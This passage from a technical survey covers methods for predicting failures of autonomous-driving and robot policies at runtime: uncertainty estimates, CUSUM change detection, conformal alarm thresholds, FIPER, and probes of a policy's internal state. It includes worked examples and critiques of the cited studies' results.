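where $m_s$ records which neurons are off in pass $s$ and $\bar f$ is the average output. Four passes that give 5, −1, 4 and 0 degrees have an average of 2 and a variance of 6.5.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both methods with SelfOracle on 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Some failures happened in moderate or extreme bad weather. Others happened in sunshine, to networks whose training the testers had deliberately introduced faults into. The sunshine failures are especially useful because the scenes are familiar and the fault lies in the policy. The figures below are averages over warnings given one, two and three seconds before a failure.

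| Method | Precision | Recall | Recall for faulty networks in sunshine | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 92% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 93% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 95% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 57% | 12.8 ms |

Ensembles did best. An ensemble of five networks was nearly as good at catching failures as one of fifty, but it raised more false alarms. When predicting three seconds ahead, the ensemble of five caught 84% of all failures but only 70% of those in moderate weather.

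SelfOracle is weak with the faulty networks because its autoencoder uses only the images. It still caught 82% of those failures one second ahead, compared with 41% three seconds ahead, probably because a car about to leave the track has an unusual view of it. Little can be done by that point, however.

Ensembles may perform worse in practice than these results suggest. Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the alarm setting that worked best on these same failures. They used driving recordings from earlier work but trained their own networks, so the networks whose disagreement they measured were apparently not the ones that left the road. It is also unclear whether they counted false alarms in normal sunny driving or in abnormal conditions, because different passages of the paper give different answers. The choice matters because SelfOracle's false-positive rate more than doubled between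 the two in the earlier study.

### Adding up evidence over time

A run of slightly odd readings can mean more than one very odd reading. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for detecting such a run. It needs two distributions for the quantity being monitored, $f$ for normal conditions and $g$ for changed ones. After each new value $\epsilon_t$, it updates a running total,

$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right),\qquad S_0=0,$$

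and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $b$. Values that fit $g$ better push the total up, values that fit $f$ better push it down, and the total never goes below zero, so a long quiet stretch can't hide a later change.

Suppose a prediction error is normally about 1 metre and rises to about 2 metres after a change, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in both cases. The logarithm then simplifies to $\epsilon_t-1.5$. With $b=3$:

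| Error (m) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the total | −0.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The alarm comes at the fifth value, although no single error exceeded 3 metres.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, apply out-of-distribution detection to software that forecasts where other road users will go. Across two prediction networks and three sets of real traffic recordings, they found that errors fall into a low and a high regime. The high regime accounted for 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the network and the recordings. An error that is routine at a busy junction would be alarming on an empty highway, so a single threshold either raises false alarms at the junction or reacts too slowly on the highway.

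Mode-Aware CUSUM first estimates which regime the latest error more probably belongs to. It then compares the error with that regime's normal distribution, adds the result to a running total for that regime, and checks the total against a threshold that adjusts to the recent spread of errors. In simulated sequences where regimes persisted before switching, the average detection delay fell from 18.7 steps with ordinary CUSUM to 11.2, at a matched level of false alarms. When the regime never switched, the delay fell only from 12.3 steps to 11.8. On one of the two networks, ROC-AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.93 and PR-AUC rose from 0.053 to 0.111, which is still low. Each check took 5.1 milliseconds, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble.

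Guo and Su created the changes themselves so that they would know exactly when each one began. They altered recorded paths in ways that were physically possible but designed to mislead the predictor, and natural changes may look different. Most of their results also assume that the monitor is given $g$, the distribution of errors after the change, which would not be available to a car in a new situation. When they replaced $g$ with a generic guess, the detection delay grew from 8.2 steps to 12.4. The monitor also can't calculate an error until the other road users have moved, so it can detect a change only after forecasts have started to go wrong.

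### Limiting false alarms with a conformal threshold

SelfOracle's threshold is only as good as the gamma curve behind it. Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any particular curve. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use it for robots as follows. They collect $M$ successful runs, note the highest score $m_i$ reached in each, and sort these highest scores from smallest to largest. For an allowed false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is

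$$\gamma = \text{the } \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } m_1,\dots,m_M ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and $\delta=0.1$, the calculation gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Now add a new successful run under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run is at most 2 in 20, or 10%.

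The argument depends on the new run coming from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and on all runs being independent. If the calibration runs took place in summer, the 10% limit doesn't apply in winter. SelfOracle's threshold wasn't conformal, but its results show the same effect. A setting meant for 5% false alarms gave 4.6% in sunshine and 11.9% in changed conditions. The limit also covers only successful runs, so it doesn't measure how many failures the alarm will miss. Estimating that would require examples of failure.

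For a car, a limit of 10% per run could mean an unnecessary alarm on one trip in ten. Guaranteeing at most one in a thousand requires at least 999 successful trips, because with fewer, the formula gives a threshold ranked above every score in the sample.

### Familiar failures and unfamiliar successes

A novelty score makes two kinds of mistake:

| | Policy succeeds | Policy fails |
|---|---|---|
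| Familiar scene | No alarm, correct | No alarm, failure missed |
| Unfamiliar scene | False alarm | Alarm, correct |

The faulty networks in sunshine belong in the top right, as does the ambulance that produces the same observation as a white car. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a road sign that was in the training data but that the network never learned to recognise, because the settings with the best overall training score got that sign wrong. The sign would still look familiar in any comparison with the training data.

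How common the bottom left is depends on the policy. In February 2026 Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured how policies cope when specific parts of a scene change. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds new camera views from real recordings, and varied the setting (countryside or city), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Each test drive lasted 200 steps, or under seven seconds, and counted as a success if the car got to the end without an incident such as a collision or leaving its lane. On average, across policies, success fell by these amounts when a single factor changed:

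| Change | Fall in success |
|---|---|
| Countryside to city | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |

The effects of combined changes don't simply add up. Moving from the countryside to the city and from day to night at once lowered success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, possibly because city lights help at night. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night at once lowered it by 81%. The 85% drop from autumn to spring looks suspicious. It probably has more to do with training an autumn policy on a single recording than with the change of season.

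The choice of network also strongly affects how often a policy fails in unfamiliar conditions. A policy without pretrained image features went from 100% success in its training conditions to 63% after one change and 49% after three. Policies that used features from large networks pretrained on internet images stayed at 85% or above after three changes, so an alarm triggered by unfamiliar scenery would usually be false for them. The best of these policies needed over two seconds to process one image, which is too slow to drive a real car, but a version that took about 40 milliseconds still succeeded 84% of the time on average in changed conditions.

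The slow policy, trained on dry summer days in the countryside, completed 99.1% of its drives in winter snow but only 60.6% in a city on a dry summer day. Mallak and Maalouf did not compute any novelty scores, but a score based on reconstruction error could easily rank the snowy road as more dangerous than the city, because snow changes nearly every pixel of the image.

### Green trees and red trees

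The 2019 experiment with the red trees shows how a model can learn to treat a harmless difference from the simulator as a warning. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had a simulated human demonstrate driving on a highway with ambulances, which were missing from the policy's simulator. The human drove badly near trucks, so neither the human nor the policy was safe everywhere. The researchers wanted to train a hand-off model that would give control to whichever was less likely to make a mistake.

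Twenty of the 106 input features described trees, which were green in the simulator and red in both the demonstrations and the final test world.

In the full method, the researchers first kept only the features that helped predict the human's actions beyond those the policy already used. For example, they discarded tree colour because it didn't help predict when the human would change lanes. For comparison, they trained a second hand-off model on all 106 features.

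The second model learned from misleading examples. Every example from the simulator was labelled "safe for the policy" and had green trees. The examples labelled as policy blind spots all came from the demonstrations, so they all had red trees. Red trees therefore predicted danger in the training examples more consistently than ambulances did, because they were present in every blind-spot example. As a result, the model gave the human control throughout the test. Its average reward was well below what a good hand-off achieved, because the human had to deal with the trucks as well.

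The model with feature selection improved as the researchers added demonstrations, and came close to the best possible hand-off. The model without feature selection stayed at the level of the human alone, even with more demonstrations. The researchers found the same pattern in a version of Catcher where the fruit had 20 irrelevant texture features.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that outlier detectors would have low precision for the same reason, since distance from the training data doesn't distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the model that failed was a classifier trained on labels and the paper didn't test an outlier detector. Still, a distance score would have had even less information than the classifier, with no labels to indicate which differences mattered.

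Discarding features is risky because a feature that matters once in 10,000 miles looks irrelevant in a small set of demonstrations. The selection step would remove it along with features that are actually irrelevant, such as trees.

### Requiring two signals at once

Another way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's output also seems uncertain. Römer and colleagues built FIPER on this idea and tested it on robots doing tasks such as stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. It has not had a comparable test on cars.

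FIPER computes its novelty score with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to predict the first one's output, using only observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which is small for familiar observations and tends to be larger for new ones. Both networks receive the policy's internal features instead of raw pixels, which should filter out some differences that the policy ignores.

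For uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible actions from the policy for the same observation, sorts them into cells by position, and calculates the entropy

$$E=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. Suppose a robot can go around an obstacle on either side. If four of eight samples go left through one cell and four go right through another, the entropy is 1 bit. If the eight samples land in eight different cells, it is 3 bits. Variance could be high in both cases, even though in the first the policy has two perfectly good plans.

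FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and warns only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues compared this rule with one that warns if either total exceeds its threshold. The "time-varying" threshold in the table is more sensitive but has no conformal guarantee, while the other two types are conformal.

| Rule | Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs not flagged |
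|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Time-varying | 91% | 65% |
| Both signals | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Either signal | Time-varying | 100% | 5% |
| Either signal | Conformal, constant | 93% | 43% |

Requiring both signals removes most of the false alarms. With the time-varying threshold, the balanced accuracy (the average of the two percentages) was 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. The warning came later, on average 30% of the way through the maximum length of a run, compared with 2% when either signal was enough. However, the either-signal alarm went off at the start of nearly every run, so it did little to predict which runs would fail.

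The version with the best overall score is the one without a false-alarm guarantee, and it flagged 35% of successful runs. For the conformal versions, the researchers had only 10 successful calibration runs on the two tasks with real robots, and they averaged their results over allowed false-alarm rates from 10% down to 1%. With 10 runs, the constant-threshold formula can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the guarantee didn't cover most of those settings. They also used the same runs to train the novelty score and set the threshold, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee, as they acknowledge.

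By design, FIPER misses any failure in which either the novelty score or the entropy stays low. It gives no warning when a policy drives confidently at an unfamiliar object, because entropy is low, or when a policy wavers between actions in a familiar scene, because the novelty score is low.

Some failures in familiar settings do raise both signals. The robots failed 40% of the block-stacking runs with an unchanged set-up. Across the tasks, failed runs in familiar settings had higher average scores than successful runs in unfamiliar ones, probably because a fumbled block soon leads to a scene the robot has rarely encountered. A robot arm can often stop at that point without harm, but a car at speed may already be too close to avoid a collision.

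## Predictors trained on the policy's own failures

Unlike a novelty score, a failure predictor needs examples of failure. Developers let the policy fail many times, usually in simulation, and train the predictor to recognise the moments that came before. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Run the policy in closed loop. At every moment, save what it observed, what it planned and perhaps the numbers inside its network.
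2. Record the time of each failure.
3. Label every moment in a fixed window before a failure 1, and every other moment 0.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the saved data.

If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of times at which failures happened and $W$ is the length of the window, the label at time $t$ is

$$y_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } t^*\in\mathcal{T} \text{ has } 0\le t^*-t\le W,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

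A label of 1 only means that a failure came soon afterwards. The policy may have been driving perfectly well at time $t$.

### How long the window should be

A hypothetical 60-second drive, saved at 20 frames per second, ends in a collision. A one-second window labels 21 of its 1,200 frames positive, including the collision frame, or 1.8%. A three-second window labels 61, or 5.1%.

The window also changes the scores. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor with a two-second window and then scored it with three different windows. The policy was DriveTransformer, which drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator.

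| Window used for scoring | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.856 | 0.176 | 0.38 s |
| 2 seconds | 0.833 | 0.261 | 0.70 s |
| 3 seconds | 0.803 | 0.315 | 0.98 s |

All three rows use the same predictor. PR-AUC rises at least partly because a longer window makes more frames positive, which also raises the score of random guessing. PR-AUC figures from studies with different windows therefore can't be compared directly. ROC-AUC falls, probably because a frame three seconds before a crash looks more like ordinary driving.

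A short window before a failure mostly contains moments when it is too late to act, so *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) looks for recoverable moments earlier in each failed run. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly the chance to avoid a collision shrinks. In a diagnostic run in CARLA, an expert program planned what to do from moments before each collision. Of its plans starting 20 frames before the collision, 43.2% would have collided, compared with 29.6% of those starting 40 frames before. The figure was 0.47% for plans made after the expert had taken over. Part of the gap arises because the expert considers only a restricted set of manoeuvres.

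A long window has the opposite problem of labeling normal driving as dangerous. *DRARL* (2025) tries to find when the cause of each takeover occurred, such as the moment a pedestrian sped up. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), which works with robot arms, avoids choosing a window. Its detector is trained only on whether each run as a whole failed. One part of the training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful run. The other finds the step where the score jumps most, treats it as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. If the scores in a failed run are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the fourth step counts as the start. In the paper's tests, this method raised balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier classifier.

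### Early predictors, from camera images to takeovers

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker, Dai and Van Gool made what they believed was the first attempt to predict the failures of driving models. They divided about 150,000 driving sequences recorded in Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a driving network to output speed and steering on the first part, trained a failure predictor on that network's errors on the second, and tested both on the third. The failure predictor needed separate data because a network makes unusually few errors on the examples it was trained on.

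Hecker and colleagues counted a failure whenever the network's steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount at any point in the next two seconds. They then assumed that a human took over in the scenes with the highest predicted risk, for 25% of the driving time. Compared with taking over at regular intervals, this improved safety by 19% when the tolerance was 5 degrees and 2 km/h, and by 154% when it was 10 degrees and 5 km/h. They suspect the gain was smaller at the stricter tolerance because of noise in the recordings. The predictor also did better than dropout sampling.

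The test was open-loop, so these failures were departures from what the human driver did, not crashes. Many occurred at intersections, where the driving network was given no route and couldn't predict which way the human would turn. Turning left where the human turned right may be good driving, so the predictor probably learned, in part, to detect places where drivers have a choice.

In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used real disengagements from three months of BMW test drives. A disengagement is a moment when the automated system gives up control or a person takes it. The predictor took in sequences of the car's own state and the number of objects the car had detected, starting up to ten seconds before each disengagement. It predicted disengagements seven seconds ahead with an accuracy above 80%.

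The follow-up, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), added a second network that used camera images, and averaged the two networks' probabilities. The camera network was good at recognising difficult places, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead, while the first network was good at detecting sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. Together they predicted failures seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy and a 20% false-positive rate.

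That accuracy probably doesn't describe ordinary driving. The data set contained 14 hours of driving and, according to the Technical University of Munich's statement *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, about 2,500 takeovers. That would be one takeover every 20 seconds, so the 14 hours probably consist of short clips, many chosen because they led up to a takeover. When failures are that common, a 20% false-positive rate produces far fewer false alarms for each correct warning than it would on a normal trip.

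### Learning from the failures of weaker policies

A good policy rarely fails, so it provides few failures to train a predictor on. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) also used failures from earlier in training, when the policy was worse. Their predictor estimates $f(x,\theta)$, the chance that version $\theta$ of the policy fails from starting condition $x$. In their driving test, $x$ is the shape of a race track and a failure is any collision with a wall.

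This works most simply when the probability of failure is a product, $f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ is the difficulty of the track and $h$ is the weakness of the policy. Suppose an early version crashes on 20% of tracks with hairpin bends and 2% of other tracks, and the final version crashes on 0.1% and 0.01%. The early version produces 200 times as many crashes to learn from, and both versions are ten times as likely to crash on tracks with hairpins. The predictor may badly overestimate how often the final version crashes, but it will still rank the tracks correctly, and a search for failures needs only the ranking.

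The search draws a batch of random tracks, runs the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the policy crashes. Across five driving policies, it found a crash after a median of 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The search took about a minute, plus five minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 2.7 hours. On a second task, keeping a simulated humanoid upright, the search took a median of 33 runs and random testing took 110,000.

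The same predictor can help to estimate how often the policy fails. The tester deliberately draws risky tracks too often and then corrects for it:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i .$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is how often track $x_i$ comes up in normal driving, $q(x_i)$ is how often it comes up in the test, and $c_i$ is 1 if the policy crashed. If a kind of track makes up 1% of normal driving and 20% of the test, each crash on it counts as 0.05 of a crash. Uesato and colleagues needed 750 runs with this method, and 11,000 without it, to get within a factor of three of the true crash rate with 95% confidence.

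The correction protects against a predictor that exaggerates risk. But if the predictor gives a low probability to tracks where the policy fails, the tester rarely draws them, and an estimate from a limited number of runs will often be too low.

The method also assumes that the weak and strong versions of the policy fail in related ways. A policy can stop making its early mistakes but keep making others that were rare during training. As a comparison, Uesato and colleagues reran the final policy from starting conditions that had caused failures in training. In the driving experiment, fewer than 20 of the tracks that had caused failures could occur in the test, and the final policy crashed on none of them.

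A large set of failures can contain only a few types of mistake. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searches for rare failures in commercial driving software, and it clusters 300 failures from one search into three distinct types. A predictor trained on those runs would have only three types of failure to learn from, despite the 300 positive examples.

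### The Structured Representation Probe

DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD are end-to-end policies, single trained systems that turn camera images into a driving plan. Each internally keeps separate vectors (lists of numbers) for nearby road users (actors), the car itself and its intentions (ego), and pieces of the road (map). In October 2026, Liang and colleagues presented the Structured Representation Probe, a small model trained to estimate the risk of failure from these vectors without changing the policy.

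The probe learns one risk direction for each of the three sources. If $x$ is a vector from source $s$, after rescaling, its risk score is

$$\ell = w_s\cdot x + b_s ,$$

where $w_s$ is the risk direction for that source and $b_s$ is a constant. The more closely a vector lines up with the direction, the higher its score. The probe then pools the scores of all $N$ vectors with a formula called log-mean-exp, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

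$$g=\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\ell_n/\tau}\Big),\qquad r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$, set to 1 in the main tests, controls how much the highest scores dominate. Suppose four vectors score −3 and a fifth, for a car about to cut in, scores 2. The plain average is −2, which would give a risk of 12%. Log-mean-exp gives 0.42, or a risk of 60%, because the one high score counts for more than the four low ones. Repeating the whole list doesn't change the result, because the formula divides the sum of the exponentials by $N$.

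However, dividing by $N$ can lower the predicted risk from a single danger when the frame contains many other vectors, unless training pushes the danger's own score high enough to compensate. For example, if the same dangerous car appears among 49 harmless vectors instead of four, $g$ falls to −1.6 and the risk to 16%.

Liang and colleagues ran each policy on the 220 CARLA routes in Bench2Drive and recorded its collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They used 132 routes to train the probe, 44 to choose its settings and 44 to test it, with a two-second window. They also trained the probe to separately predict collisions with moving road users, collisions with static objects, and rule violations. On DriveTransformer, this extra task raised PR-AUC from 0.224 to 0.261.

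The baseline in the comparison below is temporal consistency, which measures how much the policy's plans and controls have changed over recent steps. It has the highest ROC-AUC of the baselines on all three policies. Thresholds allow a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

| Policy | Monitor | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Dangerous frames flagged | Failures with a warning | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
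| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.127 | 14.5% | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 0.261 | 30.0% | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.167 | 17.5% | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 0.339 | 43.9% | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.131 | 28.0% | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 0.320 | 55.9% | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

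On DriveTransformer, the probe flags twice as many dangerous frames but warns before no more failures. This is possible because one column counts frames and the other counts failures. The researchers considered only the first failure on each route and counted it as warned if at least one alarm came in the two seconds before it, so further alarms before the same failure didn't raise the count. The average warning time counts missed failures as zero. Excluding those, the probe gave about 1.4 seconds of warning on average.

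The share of failures with a warning is also easy to inflate. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of frames, independently each time, would be useless to a driver, but it would go off at least once in the 40 frames (two seconds) before a failure with probability $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87%. Its average warning time by the same measure would be 1.2 seconds, longer than the probe's on two of the three policies. Real alarms go off in runs of consecutive frames, so they precede fewer failures at the same false-positive rate. The share of dangerous frames flagged is harder to inflate this way, because the random alarm would score only 5%.

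Liang and colleagues then tried the trained probes on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and on 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, Leaderboard 2.0. ROC-AUC ranged from 0.807 to 0.923 on the first set and from 0.769 to 0.878 on the second. For these figures the threshold doesn't matter, but for alarms it does, and in the main comparison the researchers had chosen it on the test routes themselves. A car can't do that. They therefore repeated the test with thresholds fixed in advance on the 44 validation routes:

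| Routes | Policy | False-positive rate | Failures with a warning | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Bench2Drive | DriveTransformer | 6.4% | 72% | 1.16 s |
| New Bench2Drive | UniAD | 5.5% | 72% | 1.18 s |
| New Bench2Drive | VAD | 2.7% | 69% | 1.07 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | DriveTransformer | 2.9% | 68% | 1.08 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | UniAD | 5.6% | 50% | 0.73 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | VAD | 2.8% | 65% | 1.16 s |

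The false-positive rate stayed fairly close to 5%. The Leaderboard figures are based on at most 20 failures per policy, so the gap between 50% and 68% may be due to chance. All the routes are in CARLA, and the policies are the ones that produced the training failures.

### Whether the internal state adds anything

The main comparison can't establish that a policy's internal state contains a warning of failure that can't be found elsewhere. The three baselines calculate risk from plans, controls and the predicted motion of other road users, and Liang and colleagues don't report training any of them on failure labels. The probe had both the internal state and the labels, so either could explain why it outperformed the baselines.

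Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained one classifier on 512 numbers from inside the driving model VAD and another on 24 numbers available without looking inside it: the car's own motion, the route command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. Both classifiers used the same labels, which came from recorded human driving. A third classifier used both sets of numbers. The results are given as ROC-AUC.

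| Failure to predict | Internal state | Motion, command and plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan over 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Final heading over 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Plan passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

The 24 numbers predict better than the internal state alone, although the internal state scores a strong 0.868. Adding the internal state to the 24 numbers made no statistically clear difference in any of the three comparisons. The first row is a little circular because the planned path is half of the calculation that produces the label. The boundary and clearance rows are a fairer test because they depend on the positions of road edges and other road users, which the 24 numbers leave out.

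The heading result also shows how a predictor can score well without recognising failures. Large heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a predictor using only the route command scores 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where most of these errors happen, every classifier performed close to chance.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, started with a monitor that used only internal vectors, then added the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. On recorded driving, adding the distances improved the ranking of risky plans for all four policies tested, so the policy's visible predictions were still useful alongside its internal state. In a closed-loop simulator full of dangerous situations, the car braked to a standstill whenever the monitor raised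 an alarm. This reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 26.5% with the internal vectors alone, and to 23.7% with the distances added.

Advani and colleagues' results don't show that the internal state is never needed, because they tested VAD only in open loop and used small classifiers, and a different classifier might extract more. The obvious next experiment is to train a classifier on the same 24 numbers with Liang and colleagues' closed-loop failures. Liang and colleagues' own tests provide some evidence about the likely result. Deleting the ego vectors from the trained DriveTransformer probe cut PR-AUC on the new routes from 0.363 to 0.217, while deleting the map vectors made almost no difference. Much of the probe's signal therefore comes from the part of the network that describes the car's own motion and plan, and a monitor can get most of that information without reading the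 internal state.

### Whether policies predict other vehicles or use rules of thumb

A policy's internal state can give timely warning of a collision only if it contains some prediction of where the other vehicle is going. Jeon, Kim and colleagues tested for such predictions in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (June 2026). Without them, a policy could still do well in simulation with a rule such as "follow the car in front at a safe distance", which works in most scenes but fails when another car cuts in.

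They trained one policy by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, on increasing numbers of scenes from Waymo's recordings. They divided the area around the car into an 8-by-8 grid and trained linear probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the policy's raw input. The gain in the table is the difference in F1 between the two kinds of probe, in percentage points, so it measures how much the policy's processing adds.

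| Training | Scenes | Runs with a vehicle collision | Gain, 1 s ahead | Gain, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 18.3% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Imitation | 10,000 | 7.3% | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Imitation | 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 9.1% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 6.0% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 2.3% | 5.6 | −0.8 |

More data improved the imitation policy's driving and predictions up to about 10,000 scenes. Even then, F1 stayed below 10% for other vehicles, compared with above 50% for the car's own future position. More surprisingly, the reinforcement learning policy's collision rate fell by more than half between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, while its prediction gain four seconds ahead disappeared. Its driving improved without better long-range predictions, at least of the kind a linear probe can find. A third model,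 SMART, which learns by imitation to predict the paths of many vehicles at once, kept its advantage at longer range.

Policies trained on larger datasets learned to ignore distant vehicles, but among nearby vehicles they still didn't clearly favour those approaching over those moving away.

Jeon and colleagues also removed all other vehicles from 10,000 test scenes. Both policies then left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should have become easier. Scenes with a single car are rare in the training recordings, and the policies had apparently learned to use surrounding traffic as a cue for where to drive. The effect shrank with more training data.

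Before collisions, the imitation policy's signal for the vehicle it was about to hit was weak and scattered until the last ten steps, or one second. The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern in far fewer collisions. This is weaker evidence that the policies recognise threats late than it seems, because the analysis covers only runs that ended in a collision. It would exclude a run in which the policy recognised a threat three seconds ahead and braked in time. The late signal still limits a failure predictor, because the collisions it needs to predict are the ones where the signal comes late.

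On the evidence of this study, the policies form some predictions about other vehicles, mostly for the next second and for simple movements, and combine them with shortcuts that happen to suit the training data.

### Correlation and cause

A probe finds a pattern that correlates with failure, but the policy may not use that pattern, and changing it might not prevent the failure. For instance, deleting the ego vectors from Liang and colleagues' probe showed what the probe depended on but did not change how the policy drove.

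To test for a cause, someone has to change the internal state and see what the policy does. Jeon and colleagues did this by adding a probe's direction for a chosen grid square to the policy's internal features for another vehicle,

$$g'_o=g_o+\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}w_l^{s},$$

where $g_o$ is the vector for vehicle $o$, $w_l^s$ is the direction for square $l$ at future time $s$, $S$ is the set of future times and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. In effect, they made the policy's internal prediction place the vehicle somewhere else. In most cases they put it in the car's way and checked whether a second probe found a different plan for the car. In the rest they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved.

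The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. Corrections alone worked in 20 of 34 cases. The imitation policy usually changed its path around a vehicle in the way (20 of 23 cases) but rarely sped up when the road ahead cleared (4 of 15).

This is evidence that predictions of other vehicles influence the plan. However, the researchers only used a probe to read the plan from the network a fraction of a second after the change. They didn't let the altered policy drive on to see whether it avoided a collision. They judged a fairly small number of cases by hand-picked criteria. In a few examples they also tried random changes, which left the plan as it was or made it worse, but they give no success rate for these.

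A signal that only correlates with failure may be enough for an alarm. If failures cluster in turns, an alarm that goes off during turns will catch many of them, although it will also go off during turns that the policy handles well. The alarm becomes unreliable when the correlation no longer holds, for example after an update that fixes turning. Developers who want to repair the policy need to know what causes the failures, because suppressing a signal that only accompanies them would turn off the alarm without preventing the failures.

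### Failures the simulator never produces

With enough data, a classifier trained on these labels approaches $P_{sim}(y=1\mid o)$, the probability that a failure follows observation $o$ in the simulator. The relevant probability on the road is $P_{road}(y=1\mid o)$. In the simulator without emergency vehicles, driving on in front of a big white vehicle never leads to a failure, so those moments are labeled 0. The predictor learns to treat the observation as safe, and more simulated driving moves its predicted failure probability closer to 0. A novelty score would at least provide no evidence either way about the outcome.

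The policy's internal state doesn't help the predictor, since it comes from the same observations. Weaker policies hit walls and cars more often, but no version of the policy can block an ambulance if the simulator doesn't include ambulances.

A predictor might still flag some failures that were never simulated, because they develop like the failures it was trained on. A sofa in the road could lead to a late swerve and an unstable plan, similar to those before other crashes. Blocking an ambulance has no such warning signs, since the car drives smoothly throughout.

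What a predictor learns also depends on which failures its developers chose to record. Liang and colleagues' labels cover collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and leaving the route. A car that delayed an ambulance for a minute without hitting it would count as driving safely, even if the simulator included many ambulances.

Records of real takeovers, like those Kuhn and colleagues used, can include events that no simulator contains. But someone has to experience each kind of event first, and TUM acknowledges in its statement that the system can recognise only the kinds of situations it has encountered before.

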